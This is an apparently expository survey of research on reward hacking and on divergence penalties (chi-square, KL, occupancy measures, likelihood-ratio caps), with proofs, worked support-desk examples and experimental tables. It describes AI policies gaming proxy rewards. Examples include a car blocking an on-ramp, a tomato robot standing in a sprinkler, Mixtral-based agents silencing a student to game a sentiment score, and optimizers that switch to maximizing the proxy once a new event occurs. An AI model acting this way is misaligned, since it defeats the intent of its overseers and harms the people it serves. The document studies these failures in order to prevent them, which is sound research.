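| Likelihood-ratio cap | 22.5% | 74.0% | 3.5% | 1.8 |
| Chi-square | 24.7% | 69.5% | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| KL | 28.0% | 63.0% | 9.0% | 4.5 |

The likelihood ratio rises linearly with the reward under chi-square divergence but exponentially under KL, so under KL, rare actions with very high scores gain the most.

Being in the middle is by itself a weak argument for chi-square divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues make a stronger one, which starts from the reason people choose a proxy.

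### Proxies that track the true reward

As in the earlier traffic example, a proxy usually tracks what people want under ordinary behaviour, and Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let $v$ be the true reward, and let $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_v$ be the standard deviations of the proxy and the true reward under the reference. The proxy has correlation $\alpha$ with the true reward if

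$$\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{r-\mathbb{E}_p[r]}{\sigma_r}\cdot\frac{v-\mathbb{E}_p[v]}{\sigma_v}\right]=\alpha>0.$$

The definition allows the proxy to be badly wrong about actions the reference never takes. It also covers learned rewards. If a reward model's mean squared error under the reference is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least $1-\epsilon$.

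Suppose that at the support desk a fix is really worth 1 point, a hand-off 0 and a brush-off −1. The proxy overrates every brush-off by three points, but the staff brush off only 2% of customers, so the correlation between proxy and true value across the staff's responses is still 0.69.

### The lower bound on true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any policy $q$ that does only things the reference sometimes does,

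$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[v]-\mathbb{E}_p[v]}{\sigma_v}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\mathbb{E}_p[r]}{\sigma_r}-\sqrt{(1-\alpha^2)\,\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)}\right).$$

The left side is the gain in true reward, in standard deviations. The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, also in standard deviations. The second term is the largest part of that gain that could be fake. It is zero if the proxy is perfect and grows with the policy's distance from the reference.

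The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, then subtracting $\alpha$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance $1-\alpha^2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz bound given earlier, its average can shift by at most $\sqrt{(1-\alpha^2)\chi^2}$. Any further rise in the proxy's average must come from a rise in the true reward.

For the support assistant, the proxy reward rises from 0.46 to 0.81, which is 0.65 standard deviations. The chi-square divergence is 0.49, so the allowance for fake gains is $0.724\times\sqrt{0.49}=0.51$. Subtracting this from 0.65 and dividing by 0.69 gives a guaranteed gain of 0.21 standard deviations, or 0.11 points. The actual gain is 0.14 points, from 0.40 to 0.54.

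Now suppose a brush-off loses 4 points instead of 1. The correlation drops to 0.24 and the bound becomes negative. It should be negative, because the assistant's true reward is now 0.27, compared with 0.34 for the staff.

A worse proxy lowers the maximum guaranteed gain, despite the factor $1/\alpha$. The proxy gain in standard deviations can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the guaranteed gain is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}\,(1-\sqrt{1-\alpha^2})/\alpha$. This is $0.40\sqrt{\chi^2}$ for a correlation of 0.69 and $0.15\sqrt{\chi^2}$ for a correlation of 0.3.

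The bound is not the tightest possible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation $\alpha$. If $g$ is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

$$\alpha\,g-\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)-g^2}.$$

For the assistant, this is 0.26 standard deviations, or 0.14 points, which matches the actual gain. With three actions, only two true rewards have the same mean, spread and correlation, and the one assumed here is worse for this assistant. The two bounds become positive at the same point, so they guarantee an improvement for the same policies.

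The ratio $g/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is the correlation between the proxy reward and the policy's likelihood ratio. An improvement is guaranteed when the square of this correlation and $\alpha^2$ add up to more than 1. For the support assistant, this correlation is 0.93, so $\alpha$, the proxy's correlation with the true reward, must be above 0.365 to guarantee an improvement.

### The penalty

Multiplying the first bound through by constants gives the training objective

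$$\max_q\;\;\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_r\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}.$$

This gives a rule for how large the penalty should be, which the KL penalty lacks. The rule sets a smaller penalty for a better proxy. For the support desk, $\lambda$ is 0.39.

Because of the square root, moving a policy twice as far from the reference in the same direction doubles both the proxy gain and the penalty. So any change worth making is worth continuing until some action's probability reaches zero. At the support desk, the best policy under this penalty stops passing customers on, fixes 89.5% of tickets and brushes off 10.5%. Its true reward is 0.79, nearly twice the staff's, but it brushes off about five times as many customers as they do.

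Laidlaw and colleagues also show that the penalty can be too strict. For every correlation below 1, there are cases in which some policy would raise both rewards but no policy has a positive lower bound. In those cases, training on the bound does not guarantee improvement, although staying with the reference avoids making things worse.

### Why closeness in each state can fail

So far an action has been a single choice. In a longer task, each action also affects which situations come next. An *occupancy measure* describes the whole distribution of states and actions that a policy goes through:

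$$\mu_q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr_q(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight. A policy's discounted reward, suitably scaled, is its average reward under $\mu_q$. The theorem therefore holds for long tasks with $\mu_q$ and $\mu_p$ in place of $q$ and $p$.

The usual alternative is to compare the two policies' action probabilities in each state and average the result. Laidlaw and colleagues show how this can fail in a simulation of insulin dosing for patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy includes the price of insulin, so the optimized policy tends to give slightly less of it. Its doses in each state are similar to the reference's, but the small differences add up over time and push the patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

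They also prove an impossibility theorem. For any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, any f-divergence between action probabilities, and any increasing function that turns the divergence into a penalty, some environment contains a policy that improves the penalized proxy but has a lower true reward than the reference.

As an example of the construction, suppose the correlation is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. In three quarters of episodes, the agent's actions make no difference and the proxy is correct. Nearly all the other episodes start in a good state, worth 1 point per step. From there the agent can move permanently to a bad state, worth −1 per step. The proxy swaps their rewards. At each step in the good state, the reference moves to the bad state with probability 1%, and the new policy does so with probability 2%.

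The average KL divergence per state is only 0.0003 nats, but the time spent in the bad state rises from 12.5% to 16.7%. The proxy reward rises by 0.083 and the true reward falls by the same amount. With $\gamma=0.999$ and probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the true reward falls just as much, but the KL divergence is ten times smaller. The occupancy penalty rules out both policies because it is about 0.145, which is more than the 0.083 gain in proxy reward.

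The theorem shows that for any per-state penalty, there is an environment in which it fails. A penalty tuned for one particular environment may still work well there.

For a chatbot that answers one prompt, occupancy and per-state divergences are equal because the state is the prompt, which the policy cannot influence. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two divergences to differ as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

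### Estimating the divergence

Nobody can write down the occupancy measure of a policy in a complicated environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the likelihood ratios with a *discriminator*. This is a second neural network, trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. It assigns a number $d(s,a)$ to each state and action, and training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_q}\big[\ln(1+e^{-d})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_p}\big[\ln(1+e^{d})\big].$$

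The minimum is at $d=\ln(\mu_q/\mu_p)$, so $e^{d}$ estimates the likelihood ratio, and the average of $e^{d}-1$ under the new policy estimates the chi-square divergence. The policy then trains on an adjusted reward,

$$r(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\,e^{d(s,a)}.$$

Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization, or ORPO.

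Exponentiating a network's output is unstable, and training crashed without a limit on the discriminator's contribution to the reward. Raising or lowering the limit tenfold made little difference to the results, but any limit caps the penalty for rare actions, which chi-square is supposed to penalize most strictly.

The estimate of the divergence also leaves out the most extreme 1% of ratios at each end. The earlier example policy, which takes a one-in-a-million action once in a thousand tickets, has a chi-square divergence of about 1.0. Nearly all of that comes from the one action, so the trimmed estimate would be close to zero. Checking the theorem's bound with the trimmed estimate could be badly misleading.

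The original method gives the discriminator only a few updates per round, and Liu and colleagues also found that the resulting policies sometimes visited states that the reference never visits, where the theorem does not apply. Training the discriminator more thoroughly made these visits much rarer. They saw no such visits in the glucose simulator or in a simulator of pandemic policy, but they caution that the discriminator may have missed them.

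### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings with known flaws in the proxy.

- In the traffic simulator, where average speed stands in for short commutes, a car trained without a penalty stops on the on-ramp and blocks everyone behind it so that highway traffic can go faster.
- In the pandemic simulator, a policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
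- In the glucose simulator, the true reward measures the patient's health risk and the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
- In RLHF, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, plus or minus the standard deviation, at the best penalty weight for each method. Higher rewards are better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

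| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, actions in each state | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| Chi-square, states visited | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | – | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| Chi-square, states and actions | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | – | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
| KL, actions in each state | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
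| KL, states visited | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | – | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | – | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| Reference | −2.28 ± 0.00 | −12.26 ± 0.00 | −72.6 ± 0.0 | 16.37 ± 0.00 | 5.86 ± 0.00 |
| No penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 9.16 ± 0.80 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | – | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

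The evidence for occupancy measures is strong. In the glucose simulator, neither per-state penalty beat the reference, while the best occupancy penalty closed most of the gap to training on the true reward. The evidence for chi-square over KL is weaker. Chi-square does clearly better in the tomato world and slightly better in traffic and glucose, but KL has the best pandemic score.

In RLHF the scores of 16.94 and 16.81 are very close, given that the KL runs have a standard deviation of 0.27. The better argument for chi-square there is reliability. When another language model compared the trained policies' answers with the reference's, the chi-square runs won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL runs ranged from 12% to 54%, because one of the five hacked the reward. Chi-square also beat the reference at five of the nine penalty weights tested, and KL at only two. (The RLHF runs penalized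 chi-square itself instead of its square root, so they do not test the exact objective from the theorem.)

All of these scores depend on choosing the penalty weight by looking at the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody could do this in practice, because the true reward is unknown.

### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

A second line of work arrives at chi-square by studying a different problem. RLHF often trains its reward model on a fixed set of human comparisons between pairs of the reference's answers, without collecting more as the policy changes. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ask in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* what a policy can safely learn from such data.

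A reward model fitted this way can be accurate on average for the reference's answers and still be wrong about the new policy's. If its root-mean-square error under the reference $p$ is $e$, its average absolute error under the new policy $q$ is at most $e\sqrt{1+\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)}$. For example, if $e$ is 0.1 and the chi-square divergence is 9, the bound is about 0.32.

KL gives no comparable limit. An error of 0.1 could come entirely from a 100-point mistake about one answer in a million. The earlier figures for one-in-a-million events imply that the average error can then reach 20 points within a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the reference, but only 0.3 points within a chi-square divergence of 9.

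The quantity $1+\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)$ is called the *coverage coefficient* of $q$, because it measures how well the reference's answers cover what $q$ does. An algorithm has a *single-policy* guarantee if the amount of data it needs to match a policy depends only on how well the data cover that policy. Weaker algorithms need an amount of data that depends on the worst-covered candidate policy, and for a language model that amount can be enormous.

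Huang and colleagues obtain the stronger guarantee by changing one line of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the identity used earlier for the KL-penalized optimum, where the reward equals $\beta\ln L$ plus a constant and $L$ is the likelihood ratio. For a preferred answer $a_+$ and a rejected answer $a_-$, it minimizes

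$$-\ln S\big(\beta\,\phi(L(a_+))-\beta\,\phi(L(a_-))\big),\qquad \phi(L)=\ln L,$$

where $S(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Chi-squared preference optimization uses $\phi(L)=L+\ln L$ instead, and clips the difference inside $S$. The new function corresponds to penalizing half the chi-square divergence plus the KL divergence. The KL part is there because the optimum under chi-square alone can give an answer zero probability, and the formula for the reward then breaks down.

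The change has a large effect on rare answers. Every policy has some answer with a ratio of at most 1, where $L+\ln L$ is at most 1. If rewards span a range $R$, no answer's value of $L+\ln L$ can be more than $R/\beta$ higher, so

$$L(a)\;\le\;1+\frac{R}{\beta}.$$

With rewards from 0 to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the largest possible likelihood ratio is 11 under the mixed penalty and about 22,000 under a KL penalty. Halving $\beta$ raises the mixed penalty's limit to only 21 but squares the KL limit. The mixed penalty therefore caps the likelihood ratio at about the level one would choose for a quantilizer, without filtering samples. As with KL, this cap holds only if training reaches the optimum.

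The same $\beta$ can produce different amounts of improvement in different methods, so a fair comparison uses the best $\beta$ for each. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reference gives a safe answer worth 0.5 half the time. It also gives two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each with probability $1/(2n)$. Every other answer is worth 0. A set of $n$ comparisons may well contain neither rare answer, so the reward model can mistake the rare answer worth 0 for the one worth 1.

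Suppose that it does, with $n=100$. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time, and the chi-square method gives it 3% of the time. If each method uses its best $\beta$, DPO is still about 0.08 points below a policy that always gives the safe answer, and the chi-square method is about 0.02 points below it. The same paper gives a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails at every $\beta$.

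The general guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained policy $\hat q$ falls short of any chosen policy $q^*$ by at most about

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\big(1+\chi^2(q^*\,\|\,p)\big)\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $V$ limits the range of rewards they imply. Matching a policy with ten times the coverage coefficient takes ten times as many comparisons.

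The factor $e^{2R}$ is large, about 22,000 for a reward range of 5. Reaching this rate also requires tuning $\beta$ to the coverage of $q^*$. As with Gillen's generalization bound, more data will not reveal a harm that the raters overlook.

### What the correlation leaves out

The lower bound in Laidlaw and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 accounts for harms that nobody listed, provided the true reward used to compute the correlation includes them. However, a rare disaster can change that correlation drastically without showing up in any test.

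Suppose one support ticket in a million ends in a disaster but gets an average proxy score. If the disaster loses 500 points, the correlation at the support desk falls from 0.69 to 0.50. A loss of 20,000 points, which averages only 0.02 per ticket, lowers it to 0.018. The theorem then guarantees an improvement only for policies whose likelihood ratios follow the proxy almost perfectly. But a company that tested its proxy on 10,000 tickets would probably see no disaster and conclude that the correlation was 0.69.

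So assuming a correlation amounts to assuming that rare harms contribute little to the variance of the true reward. If that variance is infinite, the correlation is undefined.

Liu and colleagues train against the exact worst case, and their policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's while doing about as well on the true reward. They still had to choose a correlation, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to do so. They chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose by trying several values in each environment and keeping the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward. This search produces a usable setting, but it isn't evidence of how well the proxy reflects what people want.

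### When no penalty weight works

Even a developer who knew the true reward might find no good weight for the distance penalty. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski tested this in four grid worlds in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (June 2026). In each world, they trained a *frozen* policy in a version where hacking was impossible, a *hacking* policy on the flawed proxy reward, and an *intended* policy on the true reward. They then scored each policy by its proxy reward minus $\lambda$ times its distance from the frozen policy, and checked whether any weight $\lambda$ gave the intended policy the highest score.

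Write $J$ for a policy's proxy reward and $D$ for its distance from the frozen policy, with subscripts for the frozen, hacking and intended policies. If the hacking policy is the furthest away, $\lambda$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{J_H-J_I}{D_H-D_I}\;<\;\lambda\;<\;\frac{J_I-J_F}{D_I}.$$

For example, suppose the frozen, intended and hacking policies earn 10, 14 and 30 points. If the intended policy is at distance 2 and the hacking policy at distance 3, $\lambda$ must be above 16 for the intended policy to beat the hacking policy after the penalty, but below 2 for it to beat the frozen policy, so no $\lambda$ works. If the hacking policy were at distance 20, any $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 2 would work.

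The table shows the share of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed. The researchers made each policy random, either by having it favour actions with higher estimated value (softmax) or by having it take a random action 5% of the time.

| Policy and distance | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, square root of chi-square | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
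| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, square root of chi-square | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Chi-square did a little better than KL overall, but in most cases neither worked. The test is demanding because a penalty passes only if it would favour the fully intended policy. A penalty that fails might still lead to a smaller improvement somewhere between the frozen and intended policies.

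The choice of reference probably explains much of the difference from the earlier tomato results, where an occupancy penalty raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their reference on the true reward and then added 10% random actions, so a much better policy was close by. Opryshko and colleagues used frozen policies that were trained in a different version of each world and still had a lot to learn. Chi-square works well when the improvement people want is much closer to the reference than the hack is, but a developer who cannot recognize the hack cannot directly check whether this is so.

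## The case that a learned reference cannot carry the guarantee

Every guarantee so far is based on distance from the reference policy, so it can be no better than the reference. Cohen and colleagues object that the reference is usually a trained model of trustworthy people, not the people themselves.

The *demonstrator*, $h$, is the people themselves, and the *imitator*, $p$, is the model trained to imitate them. The imitator is the reference at the centre of the ball. The optimized policy is still $q$.

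### Close to the model, far from the people

With ordinary distances, two points that are close to a third are fairly close to each other. KL divergence has no such rule (the triangle inequality), and Cohen and colleagues show this with just two outcomes. Suppose the support staff never read out one customer's address to another, while the imitator does it once in a thousand tickets. Let the optimized policy be an exact copy of the imitator. Then

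$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\,\|\,p)=\ln\frac{1}{0.999}\approx0.001,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=0,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,h)=\infty.$$

The last divergence is infinite even before any optimization, because the policy sometimes does something that has probability zero among the staff. If the proxy reward favours leaking addresses, a policy within 2.30 nats of the imitator can leak them in 43% of tickets.

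The problem is the direction of the divergence. Imitation training reduces $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\,\|\,p)$, an average over what people do. It heavily penalizes an imitator for ruling out something people do, but barely penalizes it for giving a little probability to something they never do. A safety guarantee needs $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,h)$, an average over what the new policy does. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that someone who has an expert's demonstrations, but not the expert's probabilities, can calculate a divergence only in the first direction. More demonstrations may not help. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) describes a setting where no number of samples is enough to match a particular demonstrator's distribution in either direction, even though a learner could earn the highest reward with no samples.

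### What a Bayesian imitator has to allow

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which keeps a weighted list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each candidate gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the demonstrator's actions, and the imitator's own prediction is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions. In the theorem, the candidates are all possible computer programs, and a program $n$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-n}$, so simpler explanations start with more weight. No computer can run this scheme, called Solomonoff induction, exactly, but theorists use it as a model of very careful, open-minded prediction.

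Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before and is easy to describe, such as the first ticket after the company changes its name.

1. Take any program on the imitator's list. Write a second program that copies the first until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy with a nearly maximal proxy reward and follows it.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, $\Delta$. The extra bits describe $E$, the proxy reward, the score to aim for and the search itself. The second program's starting weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the first's.
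3. Until $E$ happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no record of the staff's behaviour can change the ratio between their weights.
4. The same is true of every program on the list. When $E$ happens, at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that switch to maximizing the proxy.

If $q^*$ is the policy those programs switch to, then every sequence of actions $a$ satisfies

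$$p(a)\;\ge\;2^{-\Delta}\,q^*(a),\qquad\text{and so}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^*\,\|\,p)\;\le\;\Delta\ln2.$$

The published theorem divides by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying, so its bound is looser than the one the proof gives. With $\Delta=20$ bits, a policy can earn nearly the maximum proxy reward for the rest of its existence while staying within 13.9 nats of the imitator. The bound does not depend on the staff's actual behaviour.

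The amount of training data doesn't appear either. More data helps only because events that have already happened no longer count as new, and simple new events keep coming. For example, "this is ticket number one billion" is a short description that fits nothing until that ticket arrives. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An optimizer can copy the imitator without adding any KL divergence until such an event occurs, then use its whole KL budget. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions however large their datasets become.

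$\Delta$ includes the bits needed to specify a number that the search uses to recognize a good enough policy. This number is the target score multiplied by the imitator's probability of everything that has happened so far. The target can be rounded to make the number simple, but for a history with probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, stating the exponent alone still takes roughly 30 bits. A realistic $\Delta$ could easily be 50 bits, which makes the bound 35 nats. A much smaller budget gives some protection, but less than one might expect, as the calculation for different measures below shows.

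The theorem also needs a separate premise to support a conclusion about harm. It shows that policies with nearly maximal proxy reward are close to the imitator. For the premise that such policies are dangerous, Cohen and colleagues cite other work arguing, for instance, that an agent can best secure its reward by taking control of how people award it. The theorem also shows only that these policies exist within the ball, not that training finds them.

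The imitator need not be dangerous by itself. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction, and explain why they think each is mistaken. Behaviour with a weight of $2^{-20}$ would rarely appear in samples from the imitator, but it becomes common when an optimizer searches for it.

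### The Mixtral experiment

Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, to test whether anything similar happens in practice. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Episodes lasted 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference for the KL constraint.

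The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. So they built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget over the whole episode, and raised the budget during training to 10 or 20 nats. They ran three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had earned much less reward than the rest.

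The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5 points. The 20-nat agent used KL in the first few turns to leave its own lines blank, and Mixtral continued the pattern by leaving the student's lines blank too. After that, Mixtral also predicted blank lines for the teacher, so continuing to leave them blank added almost no KL. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into each episode. The 10-nat agent's KL budget was too small for the new spacing, and it only partly managed to keep the student silent. When the researchers retrained the agents on episodes twice as long with the same total KL budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20.

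GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred each side, with 95% confidence intervals in percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% (±3.6) | 4.0% to 96.0% (±2.2) |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% (±4.1) | 29.0% to 71.0% (±5.1) |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% to 82.3% (±4.3) | 14.3% to 85.7% (±4.0) |

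Cohen and colleagues connect this to the theorem by arguing that the agent must be further from real teachers than from Mixtral. If an agent shows some behaviour in every episode and stays within 10 nats of Mixtral, Mixtral must give that behaviour a probability of at least $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a shy student's remarks with silence.

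This is plausible, but it is a guess about data that nobody examined. Blank lines after the word "Teacher" may be more common in Mixtral's training text than in classrooms. If so, Mixtral accurately models the people who wrote that text, whom nobody had reason to trust. The KL budgets are also large. An agent within 20 nats of even a perfect model of the demonstrator could do in every episode something the demonstrator does in one episode out of 485 million. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a faulty reference from the effect of a large KL budget.

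The experiment left one step of the theoretical argument untested, as the paper acknowledges. In the theorem, the bad policy is simple because "maximize this reward" is a short instruction, whereas the silence in the experiment is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The experiment does show that an optimizer can move a predictive model into a simple pattern with a one-time divergence from the reference, then stay there with almost no further divergence.

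### Whether another measure would help

Cohen and colleagues consider replacing KL with *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. They find that it does worse, even when the reference is the demonstrator itself. Under a total-variation limit, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy, because moving one percentage point of probability uses the same amount of the limit whichever action receives it. A policy that raised the probability of any other action could give that increase to an optimal action instead, stay within the limit and score higher on the proxy.

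With a total-variation limit of 0.1, the support-desk assistant brushes off 12% of customers instead of 2% and fixes no more problems than before. If the proxy gives some disaster the highest score, the assistant causes it 10% of the time, even if the staff never do. A KL limit around the staff's behavior would at least rule out anything they never do.

Likelihood-ratio caps are a more serious alternative. Since $q^*(a)\le 2^{\Delta}p(a)$ for every sequence of actions, the theorem's policy also lies within a cap of $2^\Delta$ and within a chi-square ball of radius $2^\Delta-1$. But with $\Delta=20$, the cap is about a million, which nobody would choose. Under a tighter limit, a policy can still switch to $q^*$ some of the time. If the imitator's weight on the switch is exactly $2^{-\Delta}$ and none of its other programs behave like $q^*$, the calculation for a rare disaster gives the highest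 probability of switching that the limit allows.

| $\Delta$ | Imitator's weight on the switch | Cap 10 | Chi-square 9 | KL 2.30 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 in a million | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 340 | 1 in 5 |
| 50 bits | 1 in $10^{15}$ | 1 in $10^{14}$ | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 14 |

So the choice of measure still matters a great deal when the reference is learned. A KL budget far below the theorem's 35 nats lets the policy switch one time in fourteen, while the cap keeps the probability of a switch negligible. Insofar as the argument is about how an optimizer amplifies small probabilities, it counts mainly against KL.

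The cap doesn't close the gap between the imitator and the people, however. Caps multiply along a chain. If no action is more than $t$ times as likely under $q$ as under $p$, or more than $u$ times as likely under $p$ as under $h$, then none is more than $tu$ times as likely under $q$ as under $h$. The number $u$ would repair the other two measures as well:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,h)\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)+\ln u,\qquad 1+\chi^2(q\,\|\,h)\le u\,\big(1+\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)\big).$$

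Ordinary imitation training doesn't provide such a $u$. A language model normally gives every token nonzero probability, so if there is anything people never write, $u$ is infinite.

Training does limit the total probability that the imitator gives to things people never do, which is at most $1-e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\|p)}$. For the imitator at 0.001 nats this is 0.1%, so a policy with a cap of 10 does such things at most 1% of the time. The limit becomes too weak to be useful for long answers. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a thousand tokens, which raises the limit to 99.995%. A developer also can't calculate the divergence from the training loss alone, because the loss includes the unpredictability of people's behavior.

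The divergence is also an average over the situations in the training data. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies models that predict how an environment will respond to an agent. Even a model with the lowest possible training loss may predict anything in situations absent from its training data, and a planner tends to seek out those where the model is too optimistic. The same holds for models that predict people. Testing the imitator directly, as one would to certify any other reference, covers only the situations in the test.

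### An imitator that asks for help

If the imitator never gave an action more probability than the demonstrator does, $u$ would be 1 and every ball around the imitator would lie inside the ball of the same radius around the demonstrator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator with almost this property. It is Bayesian, but instead of averaging its candidate models, it gives each action the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator.

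Suppose there are three leading candidates for how the support staff behave.

| Action | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass to a human | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Fix the problem | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Brush off | 0.02 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Ask the staff what to do | – | – | – | 0.13 |

If any of the three is correct, the imitator's probabilities are never too high. Candidate B assigns zero probability to brush-offs, so the imitator never brushes anyone off unless the staff choose to. A program that predicts a sudden switch to maximizing the proxy can no longer make the imitator switch, because one leading candidate that predicts normal behaviour is enough to prevent it.

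A parameter $\alpha$ decides which candidates count as leading. A candidate qualifies if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If the true model of the demonstrator starts with weight $w$, it stays among the leaders forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. This is because the demonstrator generates the data, so only unlikely data could greatly reduce the true model's weight. For example, the chance that its weight ever falls to a thousandth of its starting value is at most one in a thousand.

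Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the reference for KL-constrained training. Any policy within a KL budget of it is within the same budget of the demonstrator, provided the true model stays among the leaders. The same argument works for chi-square and for caps. No policy may come close to an imitator whose probabilities add up to much less than 1, so the optimizer must also be free to decline to act and ask for help. (Asking adds a little back. If the imitator acts alone 87% of the time and asks 13% of the time, the overall probability of an action can be up to 1.13 times the staff's.)

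The costs are considerable. The expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over all time satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\;\le\;\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Questions must therefore become rarer, but the bound says little about when. With three actions, $w=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.0001$, it would permit the imitator to ask about seven quadrillion tickets in a row.

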